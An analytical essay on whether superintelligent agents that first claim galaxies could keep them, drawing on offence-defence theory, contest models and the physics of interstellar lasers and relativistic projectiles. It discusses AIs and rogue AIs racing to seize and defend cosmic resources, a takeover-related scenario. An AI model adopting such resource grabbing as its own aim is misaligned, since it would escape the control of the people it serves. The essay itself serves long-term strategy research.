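# Cheap Defence and the Stability of Resource Holdings Among Superintelligences

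## The claim that whoever takes resources first keeps them

A superintelligence is an artificial agent far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some writers on the long-term future expect such agents to spread through space, take control of unowned matter and energy, and use them for their own goals. A number of them also think that whichever agent takes a body of resources first will keep it, because an attacker has to cross vast, mostly empty space, while a holder already there can perhaps protect its resources by using a small fraction of them. Most direct discussion of this claim is in essays, talks and comment threads. The more exact tools for testing it come from the economics of conflict and from international relations theory.

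Suppose one superintelligence controls 60 per cent of a galaxy's stars and four rivals control 10 per cent each. Why would none of them attack for millions of years, even though all five want more?

Five superintelligences, one with six times the resources of any other, might leave each other alone because they have a treaty they can enforce. The four small holders might be afraid of the large one, though that would not explain why the large one doesn't take their resources one by one. Or each of the five might have concluded that an attack would use up more resources than it could gain. Writers who say that whoever takes resources first keeps them have this last explanation in mind. It must apply to the weak holders as well as the strong one, and it must still apply if the four weak holders fight together.

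### Why there might be several superintelligences

The case assumes that several superintelligences exist at the same time, which is not a safe assumption. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects one country, or one coalition of allies, to become far more powerful than everyone else, because a small lead can become decisive when growth keeps speeding up. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), he describes how an actor with a temporary technical lead might take unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system and then outgrow its competitors without military action. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that the contest could end even earlier, because Earth alone has so much room for growth. If one agent wins everything at the outset, it has no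 rivals to defend against, at least until it splits or meets someone from elsewhere.

Rivals could still arise. Two AI projects might stay so close that neither can dominate, or their governments might agree to a binding treaty before either does. Rivals might also have separate origins. In working through what a war between galaxies would look like, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) starts from a future in which AIs that serve human aims have settled one region while hostile aliens or rogue AIs hold the rest. Nobody knows how likely aliens are, and estimates differ. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill gives a probability of around 50 per cent that alien civilisations would eventually settle our part of the cosmos even if all life on Earth died out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), thinks life may be very rare and would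 not be surprised to find nobody else within reach.

### The resources and the distances

The resources are matter, energy and the star systems that supply both. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on the Earth, and a superintelligence could capture much of it with a Dyson swarm (sometimes called a Dyson sphere), a very large number of collectors orbiting the star. But as Forethought points out, almost everything that anyone will ever use lies outside the solar system. On the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, a Kardashev III civilisation uses the output of a whole galaxy.

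Reaching empty star systems may take little energy. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AI and some very small general-purpose robots, which would build an industrial base on arrival, including a radio telescope array to receive further instructions. The estimate does not cover the resources needed to take a system where someone else's robots have been at work for a million years.

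Information cannot travel faster than light. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so an agent there sees the Milky Way as it was about 2.5 million years ago. Anything it sends in response takes at least another 2.5 million years to arrive, by which time the information it acted on is at least 5 million years old. Between neighbouring stars, the delay falls to years or centuries. This is why writers on the subject care whether the two sides are in the same galaxy.

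### The argument, step by step

The case for lasting possession has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A holder can make an attack on its resources cost more than the attack would yield.
2. It can do this before its rivals are able to strike.
3. Rivals who pool their forces do not change the result.
4. The rivals want the resources. They do not want the holder's destruction for its own sake.
5. So the first distribution lasts, apart from voluntary trade and gifts.

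Premise 1 is that attacking a holder is unprofitable, which is a weaker claim than that holders are invincible. An attacker might win and still lose more than it gained. Millidge argues that the attacker would probably use up more resources in the war than it could recover by settling what remained of the defender's galaxy. In his example, an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would end up with fewer if it went to war with its neighbours than if it stayed at home and converted its own galaxy. Writers call this condition cheap defence, or "defence dominance", though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

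Most descriptions begin with the defences already in place, so the premise about timing is easy to overlook. According to Millidge, a first strike would need far fewer resources to defeat a civilisation that has only just spread through its galaxy than to defeat a mature one. Millidge also expects short wars early in a galaxy's history wherever two groups of settlers arrive at about the same time. The first arrival therefore needs a long enough lead to build its defences, and how long depends on how fast it can build and how close its nearest rival is.

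Published reasoning on the subject is mostly about one attacker and one defender, and Millidge says in a footnote that he does not cover wars between coalitions. In the galaxy with five holders, a coalition is the natural worry, because no small holder could hope to beat the large one alone, but together the four hold 40 per cent of the stars against its 60. If defence takes so few resources that a holder with 10 per cent is safe from one with 60, then a holder with 60 ought to be safe from a group with 40, provided that only the total resources each side uses matter. That may be false, since several attackers might be able to do things that one cannot.

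Premise 4 concerns motives. An attacker who hates the holder, or hates what the holder does with its stars, benefits from the war even if it captures nothing, so comparing the resources it uses up with those it captures will not predict its behaviour. Millidge names ideological hatred as an exception to his own conclusion. Carlsmith discusses agents with what he calls "locust-like" values, which want to consume resources as fast as they can and have no further use for them. These agents do want the holder's resources, but they might also enjoy building weapons for its own sake, in which case an arms race that would ruin anyone else would be no loss to them.

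### Who believes it, and how firmly

MacAskill's version is conditional. Forethought argues that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, their starting distribution could in principle last indefinitely, except for trade and gifts. MacAskill acknowledges that historical defences such as castles and trenches held the advantage only until new offensive weapons overcame them. He thinks the far future could differ because a civilisation may reach technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered more or less everything there is to discover, so no new weapon could upset the balance. His argument therefore needs defence to have the advantage both before and at technological maturity, since a single period in which attackers had the upper hand could be enough to change who holds which star systems. He calls lasting defence dominance in space plausible but does not work through the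 physics.

Millidge, the claim's most detailed advocate, attempts to work out the physics of a conflict between two Kardashev III civilisations in neighbouring galaxies. He finds it "fairly strongly defense dominant" if both sides are equally capable and equally paranoid, but warns that he is not a physicist and could easily have specific things wrong. His result applies less well to the galaxy with five holders, the scenario that best illustrates the claim. He is least sure of the claim when rival factions divide a single galaxy, where he thinks offence and defence are "much more finely balanced", with only a small edge for the defender.

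Rob Wiblin states the claim more firmly than Millidge does. He presented Millidge's analysis in 2026 for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He says that "whoever grabs a galaxy first likely keeps it" and describes a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever colonised it first. He keeps the condition that defenders must prepare in advance and says that young civilisations are vulnerable, but he leaves out Millidge's remark about divided galaxies. Since he relies on Millidge throughout, his agreement adds no independent support.

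A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space combat is defence-dominant "in most respects" at perhaps 80 per cent. A reply in the discussion that follows argues briefly that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever gets there first can devote a small fraction of its resources to defence and be fairly safe unless an attacker uses far more. The same reply concedes that the most efficient large structures might be soft targets because they cannot move quickly enough to dodge. If so, a holder would have to give up its best equipment to be safe, and defence would no longer take only a small fraction of its resources.

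The 80 per cent estimate is also limited to attacks by agents who want the resources. It excludes vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches, because this wins nobody any resources. The discussion includes a separate estimate of about 40 per cent for the chance that agents in our universe could cause vacuum decay. Someone who accepted both estimates would think it quite likely that attackers cannot profit from taking resources, but also quite possible that an attacker could destroy them all. The 80 per cent figure is an informed person's hunch, and another commenter complained that it came with little argument.

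Carlsmith says people tell him "all the time" that they are confident about defence dominance in space. Their confidence surprises him, though he adds that he is no expert on the physics. His surprise seems fair, because the confidence rests on one informal analysis by a non-physicist, a conditional argument that takes the physics as given, and some intuitions about distance. All three support defence dominance, but together they justify little more than treating it as a reasonable starting hypothesis.

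### Stability, peace and goodness

Holdings are stable when no agent, and no group of agents able to act together, gains by changing them through force. People often confuse stability with peace or with a good outcome. Wiblin, for instance, begins by asking whether the universe will end up peaceful or violent, and argues from the defender's advantage that there will be little violence if attackers don't benefit from it. That is a sensible guess about agents who weigh losses against gains.

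However, a stable border does not guarantee peace. Millidge allows for an attacker that does not mind using up resources and keeps up a siege almost indefinitely. The defender loses habitats every year and can never safely concentrate its industry in one place, even though the border does not move. Peace does not guarantee a stable border either, since a holder might give up half its stars in response to a threat, without any fighting.

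Whether a stable outcome is good depends on who holds what. Forethought leaves this open. Wiblin sees an advantage in wasting fewer of the universe's resources on war, but he also says that the value of humans settling the galaxy depends on whether they are better than whoever would have taken it otherwise. Cheap defence protects cruel holders just as well as kind ones. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk points out that if some distant offshoot of a civilisation began to cause suffering on an enormous scale, nobody could fight a just war to stop it. But a decent holder with ruthless neighbours benefits from cheap defence, because otherwise it must match their weapons or lose its stars.

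A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a short summary of MacAskill's essay, raised a related doubt. The reader asked why several immortal agents with conflicting values wouldn't fight until some eliminated the others, much as natural selection works on Earth. MacAskill could reply that this kind of selection requires some agents to lose, and that under strong defence dominance, an agent that wants to defend itself need not lose. This reply depends on premises 1 to 4.

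### Why the settlement period would matter so much

If holdings are stable, who holds nearly everything in the long run depends on what happens in a comparatively short period. Wiblin describes a land grab lasting a few million years, which is short compared with the billions of years that follow. Forethought considers some ways it might proceed. Under "finders keepers", whoever is most powerful when settlement begins ends up with the most stars, and in an auction, the richest bidders at that time do. A principled scheme of allocation could avoid both results, but a mistaken principle would also have lasting effects. Later trade would not erase the effects of the initial distribution, since what an agent can buy depends on what it had to begin with.

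If holdings are not stable, a late starter that grows faster or fights better can still catch up, so there is less reason to hurry to take resources.

If whoever takes resources first keeps them for ever, each party has much more reason to hurry. Carlsmith describes a race in which each party burns huge amounts of resources to colonise as much as possible as quickly as possible, although all of them would prefer to go slower. Such a race could also start soon. Forethought thinks widespread settlement might become possible surprisingly shortly after AI begins to drive explosive technological progress. MacAskill would therefore like governments to settle some rules in advance. In Forethought's essay on improving the future he suggests, among other measures, a clause in new space laws and treaties making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement.

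## What "cheap defence" means and how much it would cost

Defence is cheap if a holder can make attacks on its resources unprofitable by spending a small fraction of what it holds. Writers on the subject often just say that defence has the advantage, which can mean at least four things:

1. An attacker must spend more than one unit to match each unit of the holder's guard, meaning the resources the holder spends on defence. The number of units needed is the cost ratio, written β.
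2. An attack costs more than the attacker can expect to gain.
3. Nobody does better by striking first than by waiting for the other side to strike.
4. The holder's resources are safe from destruction as well as from capture.

### How the four meanings come apart

Attacks can still be profitable when the cost ratio is high. If an attacker must spend ten units to match each unit of guard, but the holder has no guard, the attacker can take everything while spending almost nothing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe model a less obvious case between two equally strong states. They call it "Rope-a-Dope", after Muhammad Ali's tactic of letting his opponent tire himself out attacking. If war is certain, each state would rather defend than strike first. But winning is worth so much that attacking a peaceful neighbour is still better than leaving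 it alone.

An attack can be unprofitable even when the cost ratio favours the attacker. Under what Bressler and colleagues call the Pyrrhic Victory condition, war is so costly that a state prefers peace to an attack that is certain to succeed. They suggest that nuclear weapons could have this effect. In space, a holder that is easy to defeat might still not be worth attacking if any fighting would wreck the machinery around its stars.

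In another case from the same model, both states prefer peace to an unprovoked attack, but the attacker has the advantage once fighting begins. A state that expects an attack therefore does better to attack as well. Two superintelligences that both considered conquest a waste of resources could still fight if each believed the other was about to attack.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a defence that protects against capture but not destruction. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a draft paper that it is hard to imagine anyone taking over a nuclear power as Germany took over France in 1940. Yet a nuclear power cannot stop another one from devastating it. Conversely, a holder's machines might be tough enough to survive any bombardment, but a rival that found a flaw in their software could perhaps take control of them without damaging any.

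A high cost ratio helps a first grabber because it can then deter attacks with fewer resources. Safety from destruction, by contrast, matters mostly against rivals who want to destroy the first grabber's resources or threaten to.

### The offence-defence balance in international relations

In 1978 Robert Jervis proposed that states compete harder for security, and fight more wars, when technology and geography make attacking cheaper and more effective. He described two parts of the offence-defence balance: how effective spending on attack is against spending on defence, and how much a state gains by moving first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) write in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that most later work has dealt only with the first part.

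*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This is close to what β measures. If the attacker needs forces worth $3 million to overcome forces worth $1 million, β is 3.

Attackers can still win when β is high. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, warns against confusing the offence-defence balance with the balance of power. In the galaxy with five holders, a β of 3 would mean that the large holder needs 30 units to match a small holder's 10, and it could commit twice that. Fearon also points out that an invention can reduce the resources war takes for both attackers and defenders. This would make war more likely without changing the offence-defence balance.

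Critics object that there is no single offence-defence balance to measure. In an essay, The Course Correct gives the example of a flat country that wants to seize half of a mountainous neighbour's territory, where the attack costs three times as much as the defence. If the flat country wanted the whole territory, the ratio might fall to one to one, because the neighbour has too few people to defend all of it. If the neighbour attacked instead, its attack might cost only a sixth as much as the flat country's defence. Strengthening one border can also weaken another. In the same example, the flat country builds walls so good that a third country can release a biological weapon there without fear of the disease spreading back.

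The five holders in the galaxy form 20 pairs of attacker and target. β could be different for each pair, and for taking one star system, a thousand, or everything. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists stability, damage, vulnerability, coercion and difficulty among the things "offense-defense balance" can refer to, and doubts that it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours overall. Glaser and Kaufmann argue that earlier critics exaggerate how hard the balance is to measure.

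It makes sense to ask what a given attacker would need to take a given target. The general claim that "space favours defence" is much harder to justify, because an attacker can choose its target, aim and weapons. A holder with a β of 100 against invasion fleets but 2 against some other kind of attack should base its plans on the β of 2.

### Fearon's test on wars since 1648

If strong defences keep the peace, wars should be rarer in periods when defence is strong. Fearon checked this against the record of European wars. He thought it virtually impossible to measure the overall balance between offence and defence by classifying weapons as offensive or defensive, since several inventions usually arrive together and the same weapon can help either side. Instead, he looked at how the wars were fought, taking long wars of attrition that moved borders only a little as evidence of strong defence,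 and short wars with decisive battles as evidence of strong offence.

He then compared 1648–1789 with 1815–1913, using Jack Levy's data on wars involving the great powers. He left out the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and the First World War, because people at the time saw them as radically changing the relative power of attack and defence.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
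| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length, wars involving a great power | 4 years | about 10 months |
| Average battle deaths, wars involving a great power | 152,070 | 38,620 |

By this measure defence was stronger in the earlier period, and military historians agree. Improved fortresses made war a long series of sieges, and Frederick the Great complained that the most a prince could hope to win was a small frontier town or a territory that would not repay its cost. Under the standard theory, stronger defence should make war rarer, yet great powers fought each other more than three times as often in that period as after 1815.

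Fearon did find some support for the theory. Of the 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbours or states separated by less than 150 miles of water. This fits the theory because distance usually makes attacking harder, though neighbours also have more to quarrel about. The great powers had also avoided fighting each other for about fifty years after the invention of nuclear weapons, but they had been at peace for two long periods in the nineteenth century without them.

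He suggests that the puzzling result arises because strong offence makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, and leaders who fear losing everything become more cautious. He gives the example of a state whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the territory it controls. If war is equally likely to win it everything or leave it with nothing, the state would accept as little as a quarter of the territory to avoid fighting. If a stalemate that leaves it with half is also possible, and all three outcomes are equally likely, it would demand about 32 per cent. The possibility of stalemate therefore leaves fewer peaceful divisions that both sides would accept.

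Two periods are too few to separate the effect of military technology from everything else that changed after Napoleon, and Fearon thinks new ideas about what made a ruler legitimate also mattered. He acknowledges that, under his measure, an invention that made wars more decisive without favouring either side would look like an advantage for offence. The test is therefore far from proof that strong defence causes war, but it makes it hard to cite history as evidence that strong defence prevents war.

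The gambling effect might also be absent among superintelligences. An agent that values its millionth star as much as its first has no reason to prefer a safe half to an even chance of everything. But Fearon also argues that when defence is strong, a ruler can fight on the frontier with little fear of losing the capital. Britain, protected by the Channel, fought 19 wars after 1815, many of them on the edges of its empire. A superintelligence whose central systems were secure might raid its neighbours' outlying stars for the same reason, unless those stars were adequately guarded too.

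### Offensive advantage and the cost of peace

Even if nobody attacks, everyone might have to spend most of their resources on deterrence. Bressler and colleagues study this in their model of two states. In each period, the states choose how much of their income to spend on arms, observe each other's choice, and decide whether to attack. A war eliminates the loser, and the winner gets everything from then on and no longer needs arms.

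When defence has a large advantage, two states can keep the peace with few arms. As offence grows stronger, each must spend more to deter the other, so both become poorer even without a war. Eventually neither can afford enough arms to deter the other, and they fight.

Once attackers have the advantage and war is unavoidable, increasing that advantage further can make the states better off. Extra arms affect the outcome most when attack and defence are evenly matched. When offence is much stronger, the result depends more on who attacks than on who has more arms, so both sides spend less. Wars also tend to end sooner. Welfare is therefore U-shaped. It is highest when defence is very strong, lowest somewhere in the middle, and higher again when offence is very strong. Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century because none could conquer and hold much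 territory. New military methods then allowed three successive leaders to unify the country, and a long peace followed. They also warn that governments have often expected quick victories and got years of attrition.

This improvement depends on impatience. In the version of the model with a fixed cost of war, states limit their spending on arms only if they care enough about consuming now. Perfectly patient states spend everything on arms because the gains from victory last for ever, so a greater offensive advantage does not make them better off. A superintelligence with plans for billions of years could be close to perfectly patient. It should not count on benefiting from quick wars, and so has more reason to hope that defence is very strong.

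### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance between offence and defence changes with the amount each side invests, although the model and the definition of β make it easy to think of it as fixed. They picture a border with several points where an attacker might break through. The defender does not know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, but only so many can usefully fight at each one.

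Suppose a defender must guard ten points, at most one unit of force fits at each, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it has to overcome. If both sides have one unit in total, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. If both sides have three units, 1.2 get through. If both have five, the defender has half a unit at each point, and nothing gets through. Increasing both sides' force equally helps the attacker at first and then helps the defender.

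The same pattern appears in their model of software flaws, where an attacker can only use flaws that the defender has not found. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker will have 2.5 usable flaws on average. If both sides find all ten, the attacker will have none.

A holder that spreads its defences thinly over a vast number of star systems would be in the part of this pattern that favours attackers. It could move out of that part by adding defences, as long as there are limits on the number of ways to attack and on the force an attacker can concentrate on each. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence probably does not meet the conditions for this pattern. Defending a star system against projectiles launched from far away may be more like missile defence than like holding a border, in which case adding defences might not improve the ratio at all.

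### The cost of deterring an attack

None of these works gives a figure for how much of its resources a holder would have to spend on defence. A simple calculation with one attacker and one holder can illustrate what that figure depends on.

The calculation uses a contest function, a formula that turns the two sides' spending into each side's chance of winning. This one is named after the economist Gordon Tullock. If the attacker spends a and the holder has a guard of d, the attacker wins with probability

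p = aᵐ / (aᵐ + (βd)ᵐ)

The exponent m measures returns to scale, so doubling the attacker's spending multiplies its odds of winning by 2ᵐ. With m = 1, the formula is the one Bressler and colleagues use, except that they measure offensive advantage as 1/β. When the attacker spends β times as much as the defender spends on guarding, each side has an even chance of winning.

Let V be the prize, meaning what the attacker gains by winning. With m = 1, the attacker's expected profit is

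aV / (a + βd) − a = a(V − a − βd) / (a + βd)

This is positive only if a + βd is less than V. If βd is at least V, an attack of any size loses resources on average.

An attacker who only wants resources gains whatever is still usable after the war. If the holdings are R and a share s survives, the attacker gains V = sR. The holder therefore needs a guard of sR/β, or a fraction s/β of its holdings.

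| Cost ratio β | Guard needed if half survives (s = 0.5) | Guard needed if a tenth survives (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 17% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A traditional military rule of thumb is that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through at a given point. If half the resources survived a war, a β of 3 would require the holder to devote a sixth of everything it has to defence, which is not cheap. Reducing that share to 1 per cent would require a β of 50. Whether distance and the speed of light can produce such a ratio is a question for physics. Defence could also be cheap at a low β if war would destroy nearly everything, because that would discourage an attacker who wanted the resources.

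The formula does not include the attacker's wealth, which helps explain why a holder with 60 per cent of the galaxy might leave a holder with 10 per cent alone. If β is 10 and half the small holder's resources would survive an attack, it needs a guard of only 0.5 units. The large holder could send 50 units against that guard and win about 91 per cent of the time, but it would use up those 50 units to gain an average of 4.5.

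The winner may gain more than the resources it captures. In the model of two states, it also stops devoting resources to arms. If two equal holders have no other rivals and the winner can put its own guard to other uses, the prize is V = sR + d, and the guard needed rises to s/(β − 1) of holdings. This is about 5.6 per cent instead of 5 at β = 10, and at β = 1 no guard is enough.

### Returns to scale

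The guard required changes if doubling an attack more than doubles its odds of success. With m = 2, small attacks have almost no chance, so the attacker needs a large one. The holder is safe once βd reaches V/2, because the best attack then spends V/2 and wins half the time, which only breaks even. With β = 10 and half the resources surviving, the guard falls from 5 per cent of holdings to 2.5 per cent.

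For any m above 1, the threshold is

βd = V(m − 1)^((m − 1)/m) / m

The guard spending needed to deter an attack is lowest at m = 2 and always lies between V/2 and V. It rises towards V when m is very large, because the stronger side then wins almost every time. An attacker that can see the guard then needs to outspend it only slightly, so deterring the attack requires a guard that costs about as much as the prize.

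*Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) contains a model of this kind, in which the side that makes the greater effort always wins and the attacker's effort damages the territory it is trying to take. If the attacker can see how heavily the territory is guarded, each unit of damage discourages an attack as much as a unit of expense does.

When m is below 1, the holder can never make every attack unprofitable. The first small amount of spending buys a disproportionately large chance of winning, so a small enough raid is always profitable. Sabotage, or a search for a single fatal flaw in the holder's software, might work like this. Suppose m is 0.5, the prize is 50 units, and the guard would be just sufficient at m = 1. An attacker that spends one unit has a 12 per cent chance of winning and can expect to gain about 6 units. A realistic raid would take some minimum spending to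 launch, which would rule out the smallest raids. But even if that minimum were one unit before any fighting began, a holder with 100 units and a β of 10 would need to spend about 58 of them on its guard to deter raids.

Tullock's formula also leaves out the effect that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, because it leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged when both double their spending. A holder using the s/β rule would therefore need to know β for the size of guard it has.

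### Time, uncertainty and retaliation

The calculation compares a guard with a stock of resources, which assumes that the holder can build its defences once and they will last as long as its stars. Suppose instead that the guard wears out every year, while the attacker can save up for one large attack and then keep the captured income for ever. If the attacker values next year's income at 99 per cent of this year's, a permanent income is worth 100 years' income to it. With β = 100 and half the resources surviving, the holder would have to spend half its income on defence every year. If the attacker's figure were 99.5 per cent, the holder would have to spend all its income. Durable defences with low upkeep may therefore matter as much as a high β among very patient agents.

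The attacker might also misjudge the guard, especially if its information is thousands or millions of years old. Suppose the prize is 50 units, and the attacker thinks βd is equally likely to be 25 or 100. If the attacker knew that βd was 62.5, the average of the two, the guard would be more than strong enough to deter an attack. But under this uncertainty, a one-unit attack brings in about 1.2 units on average, because the possibility of a weak guard raises the expected gain more than the possibility of a strong one lowers it. In this model, a holder with a strong guard has a reason to let its rivals see it.

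The threat of retaliation reduces the guard a holder needs. Suppose the holder has 100 units, β is 10, half the resources would survive, and m is 1. If the attacker would also lose 10 units to a counterattack after a failed attack, the guard needed falls from 5 units to about 2.1. The threat works only if the attacker has something within the holder's reach and believes that the holder would strike back.

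## Whether distance makes defence cheap

With a cost ratio β of 50, a guard of 1 per cent of holdings could be enough. Millidge does not estimate β, but explains why it might be high. He imagines a Kardashev III civilisation in the Milky Way defending itself against another in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. The two galaxies' amounts of matter and energy are within a factor of ten of each other, and both sides have reached the limits of technology.

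The attacker has three kinds of weapon: lasers, projectiles that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and ships that slow down and stop when they arrive. In Millidge's plan, the attacker first maps the defender's galaxy for millions of years, then times its lasers and projectiles to arrive together. A projectile travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light therefore has to leave about 278,000 years before the lasers fire. News of the damage takes another 2.5 million years to reach the attacker in Andromeda, which keeps firing until then without knowing what it has hit. It sends ships only after it has wrecked most of the defences.

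Only the ships can capture resources, so an attacker seeking them uses lasers and projectiles to clear the way. But these weapons leave most of a galaxy's hydrogen in place, so a large share of the holdings might still be usable after the war. The attacker would then have more to gain, and the holder would need a larger guard.

### Lasers

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack itself. Millidge supposes that the stars of a galaxy could together deliver 10³⁵ watts to a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. He says this would vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin gives a figure of a few microseconds. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the correct figure is about 2 milliseconds, which would leave the Earth no safer.

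Another error matters more. Light spreads out as it travels, even from a perfect mirror. If the mirror has a diameter, or aperture, of D and the light has a wavelength of λ, the spot at distance L has a radius of about

r = 1.22 λL / D

Focusing infrared light with a wavelength of 1 micrometre to a spot 300 km in radius in the next galaxy requires an aperture about 10¹¹ metres across, nearly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge writes of apertures thousands of kilometres across. A mirror 1,000 km across would produce a spot 29 million km in radius.

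An anonymous web page, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, discusses the problem but overcorrects, giving an aperture of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which is at least a thousand times too large. A civilisation that can build Dyson swarms might be able to build an aperture of the correct size. A solid disc of the correct width would have about a fortieth of the area of a shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance, and at one kilogram per square metre it would weigh a tenth as much as the Moon. The hard part would be keeping its surface in shape to within a fraction of a micrometre.

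An attacker could use less mirror area by scattering smaller mirrors across the same width and synchronising them. This makes an equally small spot, but most of the power misses it. Suppose the attacker uses a million mirrors, each 1,000 km across. Each one spreads its light over a circle 29 million km in radius. Together, their waves reinforce one another in the middle of the circle, but also at many other points in it, because there are no mirrors in the gaps to send out light that would cancel them. The mirrors cover about 0.01 per cent of the full disc, so roughly that share of the power reaches the central spot.

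Gaps in an array do less harm to a telescope, because they reduce the light it collects but not the sharpness of its images. This makes Millidge's claim about telescopes more plausible. He says that a scattered array about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun could pick out features a kilometre across in Andromeda.

Another objection on the web page is that nobody could synchronise mirrors across a whole galaxy, since signals cannot travel faster than light. This limit would stop the attacker from changing targets quickly, but the attacker could still set a schedule thousands of years ahead. It could also fire a separate beam from each star at the same place, so that mirrors at different stars would not have to be synchronised.

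An attacker can hit a large target without focusing its beam to a small spot. A Dyson swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit is easy to find, because stars move predictably. If beams carrying the full output of a thousand stars covered the swarm, it would receive about 4,000 times as much light per square metre as the Earth gets from the Sun, enough to melt most materials. Correcting the aperture therefore does little to help a holder that keeps its industry around its stars.

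A habitat (a free-floating structure that houses machines or people) is much harder to hit if it keeps changing course. A laser beam from Andromeda would arrive 5 million years after the light used to aim it left the habitat. Suppose the habitat changes its velocity at random by up to 31 metres a second soon after that light leaves. Ignoring gravity, it could be anywhere within about half a light year of its predicted position when the beam arrives. If the attacker spread all 10³⁵ watts across that region, the light reaching the habitat would be about as intense as sunlight at Earth. A beam wide enough to cover the Milky Way would deliver less than a millionth of a watt per square metre.

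Dodging at this distance takes little propellant. A habitat with a fusion rocket whose exhaust leaves at 10,000 km a second would use about 0.3 per cent of its mass in 5 billion years if it dodged this way once every 5 million years. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) also recommends an unpredictable path for vessels travelling close to the speed of light.

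### Relativistic projectiles

Relativistic projectiles can correct for old information about their targets by steering. Their sensors can survey the defender's galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of flight, and small thrusters can then direct them at a particular habitat. They destroy targets by impact, so they need no explosives. A one-tonne projectile at 90 per cent of the speed of light carries energy equivalent to about 28 gigatons of TNT. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, a paper on deterrence between star systems, puts the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons at about 6.5 gigatons.

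The defender gets some warning because light from the projectile arrives first. If the projectile travels at speed v and is at distance L when it gives off the light that reveals it, the warning time is L/v − L/c, where c is the speed of light.

| Speed | Warning if seen at launch, 2.5 million light years away | Warning if seen 1,000 light years away | Warning if seen one light-hour away | Energy of one tonne (gigatons of TNT) |
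|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 2.5 million years | 1,000 years | 1 hour | 3.3 |
| 0.9c | 278,000 years | 111 years | 400 seconds | 28 |
| 0.99c | 25,000 years | 10 years | 36 seconds | 131 |
| 0.999c | 2,500 years | 1 year | 3.6 seconds | 459 |

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* gives the defender about 4,000 seconds to stop a projectile launched at 0.9c from one light-hour away. That is the projectile's full travel time, but light from the launch takes 3,600 seconds to reach the defender, which leaves only about 400 seconds of warning. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c takes 4.7 times as much energy and cuts the warning by a factor of 11, so an attacker may find the extra speed worth the energy.

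Whether distance helps the defender depends almost entirely on how far away it first sees the projectile. Today's instruments would not give much warning. Hoang and Loeb (2020), in *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*, calculate that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect the heat of an object about 400 metres across, moving at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) or faster, from 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. This would give about five days' warning at 0.1c, but only an hour and a half at 0.9c, which is less than the almost three-hour exposure the calculation assumes. A faster object would be hotter, which might shorten the exposure, but a one-tonne projectile would be far smaller than 400 metres. The telescope could see an object half a metre across only from about as far away as the Sun, which would give 55 seconds' warning at 0.9c.

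A galaxy-wide civilisation could do far better. Millidge imagines radar outposts and telescopes hundreds of thousands of light years beyond the edge of the galaxy. There is so little matter out there that a large, fast object would stand out, and collisions would make it glow once it entered the thin gas and dust around the galaxy. The defender could add clouds of dust along likely routes. A projectile travelling at 0.9c would hit a one-milligram grain with the energy of 28 tonnes of TNT. A fast craft also scatters the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space, and *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (2015) describes this as another possible signal. The attacker could keep its projectiles cold and dark, send decoys, and beam waste heat away from the defender. Millidge thinks the defender would probably win this contest.

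A defender that finds the projectile only has to push it off course, not destroy it. Suppose a laser station next to the target sees a one-tonne projectile, travelling at 0.9c, by light that left it when it was one light-hour away. The laser beam also takes time to travel, so it first hits the projectile about 210 seconds before impact. Moving the projectile 100 km to one side in that time requires a sideways speed of about 475 metres a second. If light pressure alone supplied the push, from another station off to one side, it would take about 1/350,000 of the energy needed to launch the projectile. Vaporising material from one side of the projectile would probably take less energy.

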